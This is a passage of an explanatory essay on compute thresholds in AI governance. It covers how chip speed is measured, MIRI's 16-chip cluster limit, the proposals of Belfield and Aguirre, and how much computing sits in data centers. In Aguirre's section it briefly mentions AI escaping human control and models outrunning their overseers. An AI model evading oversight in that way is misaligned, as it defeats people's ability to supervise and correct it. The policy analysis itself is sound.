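# Compute thresholds for AI: limiting the most powerful chips to secure central facilities, and what that would cost computing

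## How computing power is measured and where a line can be drawn

A compute threshold is a legal limit set in units of computing work or speed. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) would set one in operations per second. Anyone could own slower chips, but chips or groups of chips above the limit would need a licence or have to sit in secure data centers under outside monitoring. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts the limit at the combined speed of 16 high-end chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. People disagree about how much such a limit would disrupt ordinary computing, which depends partly on what the limit measures.

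### Work, speed and precision

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. Making the model, known as training, and using it both require multiplying and adding such numbers in enormous quantities, so a count of FLOP measures how much work a computation took. Training DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues.

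FLOP counts the total floating-point operations in a computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip can perform them. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but they are easy to confuse because chip makers usually write "FLOPS" when they mean the speed.

A chip's speed also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets the same chip process more of them per second. Physical simulations often need 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI models tolerate less precise numbers well, so developers moved to 16 bits and then to 8, and Nvidia's newer data-center chips also handle 4. A figure in FLOP/s therefore means little unless the number format is given with it.

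The listed speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-center chip that much of the policy literature uses as a yardstick, depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia lists a top speed of 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, nearly sixty times as many. Part of the gap arises because the 8-bit and 16-bit figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page, the speeds without sparsity are half as high, at 1,979 trillion for 8 bits and about 989 trillion for 16. A law that didn't specify whether its figures assumed sparsity would be ambiguous by a factor of two.

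### Total Processing Performance

US export officials had to settle these questions in order to control chip sales, and their answer is the measure that most later proposals borrow. The technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) give the formula for Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

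A multiply-accumulate is the step D = A × B + C, which AI chips repeat many times. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The doubled figure usually matches the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, or 989 trillion operations, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

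The same arithmetic works for the chip's other formats:

| Number format | H100 speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |

The 16-bit and 8-bit results agree except for rounding, because halving the bit length doubles the operations per second and leaves the product of the two unchanged. Multiplying by the bit length is meant to ensure this, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one format instead of the other. When the results differ between formats, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest. It also counts only speeds without sparsity, adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, and uses the theoretical peak, which it takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises.

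This makes TPP easy to establish but somewhat crude, because it describes a chip's theoretical peak speed. Real programs run slower, often much slower, because the arithmetic units wait for data from memory or from other chips, and the formula accounts for neither delay. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider operations per second more important for AI training than a chip's other properties. The Bureau seems less sure that one number is enough. The rule it issued in January combines a TPP limit with a limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

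Because few readers have a feel for 15,824 TPP, policy papers often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100, whatever chips supply it, so that ten chips of a tenth the speed make one. (A coincidence can confuse readers of the MIRI draft. The figure 15,824 appears there both as the TPP of one H100, 989 × 16 bits, and as the speed in trillions of FLOP/s of a 16-chip cluster, 989 × 16 chips.)

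### One chip, one cluster or one training run

Once a unit is chosen, a legislator can apply the limit to different things, and that choice matters at least as much as the limit's numerical value.

The simplest limit applies to individual chips. The Bureau's export rule sets the line at 4,800 TPP, which a chip reaches with 1,200 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 600 trillion at 8, 300 trillion at 16, or 75 trillion at 64. The H100's TPP is more than three times the limit. An official can apply such a rule at the time of sale from the data sheet, without knowing how the buyer intends to use the chip. But the rule ignores quantity, so it would allow someone to buy a thousand chips just under the line, which together have far more computing power than one chip just above it.

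A limit on clusters restricts the quantity of chips linked to work on one task, so the drafter has to define "linked". An earlier US rule, from October 2022, used volume. KPMG quotes its definition of a supercomputer as a system with 100 or more petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would meet the 64-bit test at their top speed. Scher and colleagues use location and wiring instead. Their draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their cabinets carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each do not exceed the limit, but adding a third in the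 same building would create a covered cluster.

Most large clusters are in data centers, buildings that supply many computers with power, cooling and fast networking. The data centers that matter for advanced AI hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Because these buildings cost so much up front, AI developers often rent computing time in them, which is known as cloud computing. A cluster's user and owner are therefore often different, which complicates any rule aimed at only one of them.

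Both kinds of speed threshold apply to a machine regardless of its use. AI chips do two different jobs, training and inference. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters until it performs well on its training data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a leading model takes a single enormous computation, while inference consists of many small ones, but the same hardware can do either, and much of it can also simulate the weather or render films. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they rely on the cluster's total speed partly to avoid having to draw one.

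A training threshold is set on the total FLOP used to train one model, and lawmakers have so far preferred this kind of threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider must then test it, manage its risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, above which developers must publish safety information and report incidents.

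Both laws place duties on a model's developer, but only if the training run is large enough. The duties apply even if the developer rents all its chips. Neither law restricts who may own hardware, so a company could buy a hundred thousand H100s and spend years using them for weather forecasts, or for inference with someone else's model, without triggering either threshold.

This precision requires somebody to know what happened inside the machines. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could supply much of that information, since they already hold billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their chips. These are probably enough to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training. However, a provider cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data. A limit on chips can be applied using only the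 chip's data sheet.

### How a speed limit caps total work

A speed threshold can still do some of the job of a training threshold, because a total is only speed multiplied by time:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the theoretical peak that the program really achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent, which they call realistic but optimistic, and training at 8 bits. Sixteen H100s then deliver 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the draft would require approval and monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it would ban training outright. Extending the sum to the two laws, and turning it round to ask how many chips would finish in 90 days, gives the following:

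| Total training work | Rule that uses the figure | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft, monitoring begins | 7.3 days | 2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft, ban | 2 years | 130 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 20 years | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California | 200 years | 13,000 |

The owner of a permitted cluster could cross the monitoring line unobserved in about a week. The draft's rules would forbid this but not physically prevent it. The speed limit does help enforce the ban, because it makes large runs too slow to be worth attempting. Two years is a long time to tie up half a million dollars of equipment on one model, and 200 years is not feasible.

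The two-year figure depends on assumptions about utilization and precision. At 30 percent utilization it rises to more than three years, and training at 16 bits instead of 8 doubles it. Training at 4 bits shortens it, because TPP weights each operation by its bits, so a cluster at the same TPP limit could perform twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8. The draft's count of total FLOP doesn't scale those operations down for their lower precision. It uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. A cluster of newer chips that stayed within the speed limit and maintained 50 percent utilization at 4 bits would therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year. This calculation doesn't address whether a model trained that way would be any good.

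The calculation also assumes that the owner uses only one cluster. An owner who could train a single model across ten permitted clusters, over ordinary network links, would cut the training time by up to a factor of ten. The draft forbids this, but enforcing the ban requires monitoring the connections between machines as well as the machines' speed.

### Why regulators look at hardware

None of these measures directly captures what a model can do, which is regulators' ultimate concern. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Computing power serves as a proxy because it is available.

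*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the general argument for the proxy. Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing power, and people can copy the first two, along with finished models, at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and keep them from a particular buyer. They are also hard to hide in large numbers. The 13,000 H100s in the table above would draw about 9 megawatts before any cooling, at NVIDIA's stated maximum of 700 watts each. They would cost about $400 million at the 2025 price given in the MIRI draft, roughly $500,000 for 16. Sastry and colleagues also point out that a handful of firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a regulator could watch new chips from the factory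 onward.

This is a good argument for regulating large quantities of hardware, but it weakens as the quantities shrink. Two H100s draw less power than a household oven, and satellites can't detect them. Sastry and colleagues also list problems that counting chips would not fix. Better algorithms and faster chips let developers do more with fewer chips, and some specialized models may be dangerous despite needing little computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing and non-AI computing out of any such regime, which means somebody has to decide how many chips count as small.

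## Proposals to cap or license computing above a set speed

Proposed thresholds for computing range from the speed of 16 high-end chips to that of about 100,000, and the proposals differ widely in what they would require above the threshold. The mildest would only make the owner of a large cluster report it. Others would make owners get permission to buy or run the chips, require them to keep the chips in an inspected building, or leave the most advanced work to a single international body.

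### Reporting large clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Owners had to report the cluster's location and computing power, but they did not need permission to build or use it. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines in a single data center, connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

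The order did not specify a number format, so its threshold is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or about 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. Even the smaller cluster would draw about 35 megawatts before cooling, so the rule applied only to very large operators.

A separate provision covered developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at full speed, could do that many operations in 10⁶ seconds, or just under twelve days. The cluster reports would therefore have shown the government who could carry out such a training run, whether or not anyone had announced one. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the reports were meant to keep a company from training a frontier model (one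 at or beyond the largest scale so far) without the government's knowledge. The worry was that such models might help people make cyberweapons or biological weapons.

### Permission to buy chips

A government that knows who has the chips could also make access to them depend on good conduct. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggests that a company should be able to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if it submits to oversight. This could eventually include risk assessments, data-center audits and independent tests of its models. He would apply the same condition to countries through a treaty he calls the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safety rules.

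The treaty copies part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Belfield argues that such controls would suit chips even better than nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not buy a stockpile, leave the system and remain competitive for long.

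Belfield defines the controlled goods as high-end data-center AI chips but gives no figure in operations per second. He cites an estimate that they make up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Members would build the system in four phases. They would start with a registry of chips, then add supplier audits and security features on the chips, and withhold chips from states outside the agency's system only in the last phase.

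He fears that an unsafe or poorly secured AI system built in one country could harm others. He also expects some states to offer themselves as "compute havens", like tax havens, where developers could escape regulation at home. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that China could see it as hostile. On China, he replies that US export controls already cut the country off from advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

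The proposal also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the most capable AI will continue to need the largest computers. He says the case for the treaty would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many separate sites removed that need.

### A ceiling on training and on running speed

Under Belfield's scheme, a developer that satisfies the regulator can train a model of any size. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants a ceiling that would apply even to compliant companies. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He wants to prevent AI that is at once highly autonomous, broadly capable and at least as intelligent as the best human experts. He thinks such systems would concentrate power in a few companies, replace most mental work, make weapons of mass destruction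 easier to obtain, tempt rival states into war and escape human control. He does not think safety testing is enough, because many of these dangers would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want.

Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025) give example caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The training cap is meant to limit how powerful a model can become. The running cap limits how quickly it can operate, since a model that thinks hundreds of times faster than its overseers is hard to supervise even if it is no cleverer than they are. The research group Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Aguirre's limit, so his training cap would have allowed every model of that time but soon stopped training runs from growing.

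A developer could evade a cap on total training compute by training a huge model, using it to write training data for a small one, and counting only the small one's FLOP. Aguirre closes this gap by counting every computation that could have affected the final model, so the total for a small model trained on a larger one's output includes the larger one's total. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) also adds to the original count. Failed attempts that a person looked at and threw away do not count.

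The running cap is harder to apply. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation behind each new output divided by the time between outputs, and says this roughly equals the cluster's total speed when a model runs steadily. But a commercial chatbot gives millions of unrelated answers at once. If a regulator treats them as one series, the whole cluster's speed counts, and a popular service could exceed the cap. If the regulator treats each conversation as a separate series, almost no service would come near it. The definition in the *Appendixes* does not settle which reading is right.

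Aguirre also outlines how a government could put the caps into effect, in a sequence he calls a "gate closure". The US executive branch would first ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would go to companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. The US government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

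Within about a year, the government would require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers would have to build controls into AI hardware, with stricter ones for any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", a system that receives data on its activity and approves or refuses further computation. In the third step, the United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency to oversee it. Eventually, the chips would report their use directly to that agency. With its members' consent, the agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

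Aguirre would regulate systems below the caps through safety requirements and liability. The more a system combined autonomy, generality and intelligence, the more evidence of safety its developer would have to provide, and developers of the most dangerous combinations would be liable for any harm regardless of fault. A developer could avoid this strict liability by staying under a lower compute threshold, at most a tenth of the caps.

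### Keeping large clusters in monitored sites

MIRI's draft agreement, which supplies the 16-chip limit, is based on a much more pessimistic assessment. Scher and colleagues think developers using present methods are not on track to control an AI far more capable than people, and that building one could cause human extinction. They say even a 10 percent chance would be unacceptable. They therefore propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing models.

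Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a facility that its government had declared to the coalition, with its chips open to monitoring. The owner would retain ownership of the chips and could use them remotely. The speed limit would therefore determine which clusters face rules on location and supervision, and someone with a hundred thousand chips could continue to run them for permitted work.

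The prohibitions come from the training limits. A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved it in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could inspect the model during training and order a pause. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

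Models that already exist need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition could not recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them and bans only further training above 10²³ FLOP.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same 16-chip limit but is looser in several places. It measures only a cluster's speed, whereas the later draft also counts memory to make it harder to train one model across several small clusters. The earlier version gives the agency 30 days to respond to a training request and treats silence as approval unless the agency asks for more time. It also shares authority among more states, through a 15-member council, while the later draft begins with just the United States and China.

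Other writers would let advanced work continue, but only in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes an international body with a monopoly on developing advanced AI models. It would work in a single facility, among the most secure on Earth. It would concentrate on designs that are safe from the start and share the benefits among its member countries. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares the arrangement to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and stresses that it would take this research out of private hands.

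Belfield proposes a less exclusive version, in which the United States and its allies would form a partnership with companies to carry out frontier training at high-security facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and absorb the remaining projects later. He calculates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that, so much of the concentration would happen anyway, which is part of why he would rather have a public partnership control it.

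People who accept the danger disagree about whether such a laboratory would reduce it. Supporters hope that a single cautious project, free from competition, could use increasingly capable AI to work out how to control still more capable AI. Scher and colleagues allow that this might work if the developers were far more cautious than the field is today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to try. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively concludes instead that an international project is the best feasible option. Its main reservations are that the arrangement would be very unusual, might make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies, and would concentrate power.

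### The limits on one scale

The table converts limits on speed directly into H100-equivalents, using the chip's 16-bit speed. Limits on total training computation don't specify a speed, so for those the table gives the number of H100s that would perform that much computation in 90 days, on the same assumptions as before.

| Rule | Limit | H100-equivalents | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
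| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP of training | 2 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | 13 | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | 16 | Chips must sit in a declared facility |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | 130 | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one cluster | 1,000 | Regular permission from a remote governor |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | 1,300 | Registration |
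| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations of training | 13,000 | Report to the government |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center | 101,000 | Report to the government |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model | 101,000 | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP of training | 130,000 | Ban |
| Belfield | State-of-the-art chips in large quantities | No fixed figure | Export only to compliant states |

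Aguirre's speed limit, the highest, is about 6,300 times MIRI's, the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the amount of training each considers too dangerous to allow. MIRI would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP and Aguirre at 10²⁷, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of about six comes from how long it would take to reach those training caps at the speed limit. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit could reach his cap in 116 days, while 16 H100s at full 16-bit speed would need two years to reach MIRI's.

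Oversight in Aguirre's scheme begins far below his 10²⁰ figure, at clusters with the speed of about 1,000 H100s, which need a remote governor's permission. This is a better comparison with MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, because both separate hardware that an owner may use freely from hardware that somebody watches. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 60.

The remaining difference comes from how large a model each proposal would let developers build. Aguirre would allow models somewhat larger than the largest of 2025. An owner with 900 unwatched chips would need decades to exceed his training cap, so he can ignore clusters of that size. MIRI would set its limit on new training below the level that leading developers had already reached, and the same owner could exceed that limit in about two weeks.

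The executive order used the same number as Aguirre's running cap, but only as a threshold for reporting. A reporting threshold can be high because its purpose is to inform officials about the few clusters able to train the next leading model, and missing a smaller one does little harm. A ban needs a much lower threshold if a single hidden cluster could defeat it.

### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the number, some of which conflict. The main one is that it fits the training limits, because an unmonitored owner could do small-scale work but would take impractically long to complete a banned run. They add that small-scale training probably poses little risk, provided governments also restrict research into better AI methods.

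Another reason is that few people would notice the limit. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and a collection of old game consoles would not reach the threshold. The 25-gigabit connection speed in the definition also helps exclude ordinary users, since home and office internet links are slower. The limit would apply to institutions, because the draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, along with a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system that holds 72 newer chips.

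Smaller sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They call the outcome unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. This difficulty would support a higher limit, but they use it only to explain why they did not set a lower one. They warn that the coalition might one day have to reduce the limit to 8 anyway. The notes to the earlier treaty draft describe 16 as twice the number that MIRI's associated book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls clearly safe.

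MIRI acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. It hopes that a two-year run on such a cluster would be long enough for someone to notice.

Hidden sites a little above the limit are a harder problem. Under MIRI's assumptions, 130 H100s could complete a banned run in 90 days, and 1,000 could do it in 12. Scher and colleagues consider detection difficult or uncertain at these sizes. Lowering the legal limit from 16 to 8 would not help, because a site with several hundred chips is illegal under either limit. The draft's success depends much more on sales records, informants and inspections than on the exact limit.

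### Whether 16 is too low

One objection to restricting clusters of 16 H100 chips to secure facilities is that they are far too slow to train leading models. At 50 percent utilization and 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about 1,981 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest runs of 2025. Those runs caused no catastrophe, so on this view there is little reason to restrict a cluster that can't repeat them within a human lifetime.

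Regulators could use this objection to set a different limit. Suppose better algorithms let developers match the 2025 frontier with a tenth of the computation, and regulators want an unmonitored owner to need 50 years to do so. The limit would then be about 64 H100s, or 32 if the owner trains at 8 bits, as MIRI assumes.

Even under the objection's own assumptions, the limit would be only two to four times MIRI's figure of 16. Allowing for some improvement in algorithms and asking for a margin of decades accounts for most of the gap between 16 and danger, which the objection puts at thousands of years.

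MIRI also argues for a low limit because algorithms are improving. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, and it expects an agreement to take effect one or two years after the proposal. After two years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. That earlier requirement is more than twice the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI describes as a near-frontier model of 2025.

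This reply is sound, but it doesn't explain the disagreement, because the objection already allows for a tenfold improvement and two years of progress at MIRI's rate gives a ninefold one. The reply is also strongest for the period before the agreement starts, because the draft's ban on research into AI methods should slow the improvement afterwards, if the ban works.

The two sides differ over the starting point. The objection is based on treating the largest existing models as proof of what is safe and leaving a margin below them. MIRI agrees that those models were not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about, but it sets the ban 500 times lower than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP because it thinks the frontier may be close to serious danger. It points out that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, and that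 there were anecdotal signs of AI speeding up AI research. It argues that, with so much uncertainty, the world should stop well short of that danger.

The cap on unmonitored chips depends on the training limit, and MIRI admits that nobody knows where that limit should be. It calls its own figure a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to create a superintelligent AI. If training is banned above 10²⁴ FLOP, 64 unmonitored chips are too many, because someone could use them to exceed that limit in six months. If 10²⁶ FLOP is safe, caps of 16 and 64 chips are both stricter than necessary.

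The figure could also be too high. If somebody found a way to train such a system with 10²⁰ FLOP, a single H100 could do it in about 28 hours at full speed, and limiting clusters would not prevent it. Scher and colleagues rely on restricting research to prevent such a discovery.

### Political standing

None of these caps is law. Governments have used computing thresholds mainly to decide which developers must report or test their models, and even that has met resistance. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used a training-compute threshold to define the models it covered, but the governor vetoed it. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 ended when the next president took office.

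Supporters of compute thresholds don't necessarily support caps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models for closer scrutiny. It also cautions against treating a threshold as an end in itself and recommends a procedure for updating it. MIRI's proposed ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below the EU's threshold but at five times MIRI's limit.

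Those who propose these limits see political will as the main thing missing. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with measures to build trust, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as concern grows. Aguirre likewise says that governments have the technical means to act but lack the will.

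In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. The statement did not specify a limit on chips. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) cites such calls in support of an international prohibition and still presents the draft as one example of what governments could sign.

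Belfield's plan is the smallest departure from existing policy, because the United States and its allies already restrict exports of advanced chips. He still expects the new institutions to take years or decades, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for thirteen years before its members settled on a model agreement for inspections.

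## How much of the world's large computing already sits in data centers

Defenders of a speed limit argue that it would change little, because the fastest chips are already in large data centers and most users reach them over a network. MIRI makes this case for its draft agreement, under which large data centers could stay where they are and only some smaller clusters would have to move. MIRI doesn't think moving would be much of a burden, because the owners would then work as cloud customers already do.

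Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about the very largest computations. They say that only large companies could rent enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which they price at no less than $100 million. (The chip prices and utilization they assume actually give about $520 million.)

The argument combines three claims: AI chips are in data centers, most of the world's operations per second are there, and the largest training runs happen there. The evidence is good for the training runs, fairly good for the AI chips and poor for the world's total operations per second, which includes gaming cards, consoles, phones and cars. How much each claim matters depends on how low the limit is.

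### Where the AI chips are

Belfield cites an estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made the estimate, and Sastry and colleagues published it. "High-end" here means made with a manufacturing process of 7 nanometres or finer, which includes the processors in many phones.

Sales data make the estimate plausible. A table from Epoch AI lists about 870,000 AI chips sold in 2022, although it omits most of Google's chips for that year and all of Amazon's and AMD's. IDTechEx puts the smartphone market that year at about 1.2 billion phones. If only a quarter of those phones had high-end processors, the number of AI chips in the table would equal about 0.3 percent of the number of high-end phone processors alone.

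But this figure shows how few chips a rule would affect, not where they are. It also counts an H100 and a phone processor as one chip each, although the H100 is far larger and faster. Measuring by silicon gives a bigger share. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's most advanced chip production in 2025, based on manufacturers' revenue, estimated chip sales and the number of chips that fit on each wafer, the silicon disc they are cut from. This differs from the 2022 figure partly because AI has grown and partly because the definition of "advanced" is narrower, covering only processes of 3 to 5 nanometres.

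Ownership is better evidence of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. The share held by these five American companies, often called hyperscalers, rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting chips smuggled past US export controls.

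To produce these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, using earnings reports, analysts' research and press coverage. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and reports of large purchases. It doesn't try to establish which country or building the chips are in. But a company with a million AI chips almost certainly has to keep them in data centers, because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling.

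That leaves about 24 percent of the total with other owners. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so these owners hold nearly 5 million. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them, but it thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data-center capacity. Others include the AI developer xAI, scientific laboratories, and businesses that buy their own machines for control or privacy. Most of these chips are probably in data centers too.

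Businesses that keep machines on their own premises are the main exception. The consultancy Deloitte forecasts that this market will exceed $50 billion in 2026, compared with at least $400 billion for large AI data centers. These businesses buy the same chips and racks as the cloud companies. A box of about eight chips costs them $300,000 to $500,000, and a rack of up to 72 costs $3 million to $5 million. If they spent the whole $50 billion on racks at $4 million each, they would buy 12,500 racks, and each would be a covered cluster under MIRI's draft. The real number of sites would be smaller, because many buyers would put several racks in one place, and some would put them in a data center of their own.

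*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that started up between 2019 and early 2025, using public information mainly from company announcements, a public ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models. Companies' share of the machines' total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. Machines in the United States supplied about 75 percent of the total and those in China 15 percent. China's share is higher than in Epoch AI's data, partly because the paper groups machines by location, while Epoch AI groups them by owner and uses a later date.

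The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the shares are broadly representative. Its size cutoff is a more serious limitation for the argument about location. The dataset includes a machine only if, when it started up, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, at 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit FLOP/s, so a new machine had to match about 2,000 H100s. The dataset therefore can't show where recent clusters of 16 to 2,000 H100s are, and MIRI's draft would cover all of those.

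### All the world's operations per second

It is much harder to show that most of the world's computing speed is in data centers. At the H100's 8-bit speed, 20 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second. The 1.2 billion phones from 2022 would match that at 33 trillion operations per second each. Most were surely slower, but phones from several years are in use at once, and newer ones are faster. Deloitte says people bought hundreds of millions of phones and personal computers with AI circuits in 2025 alone.

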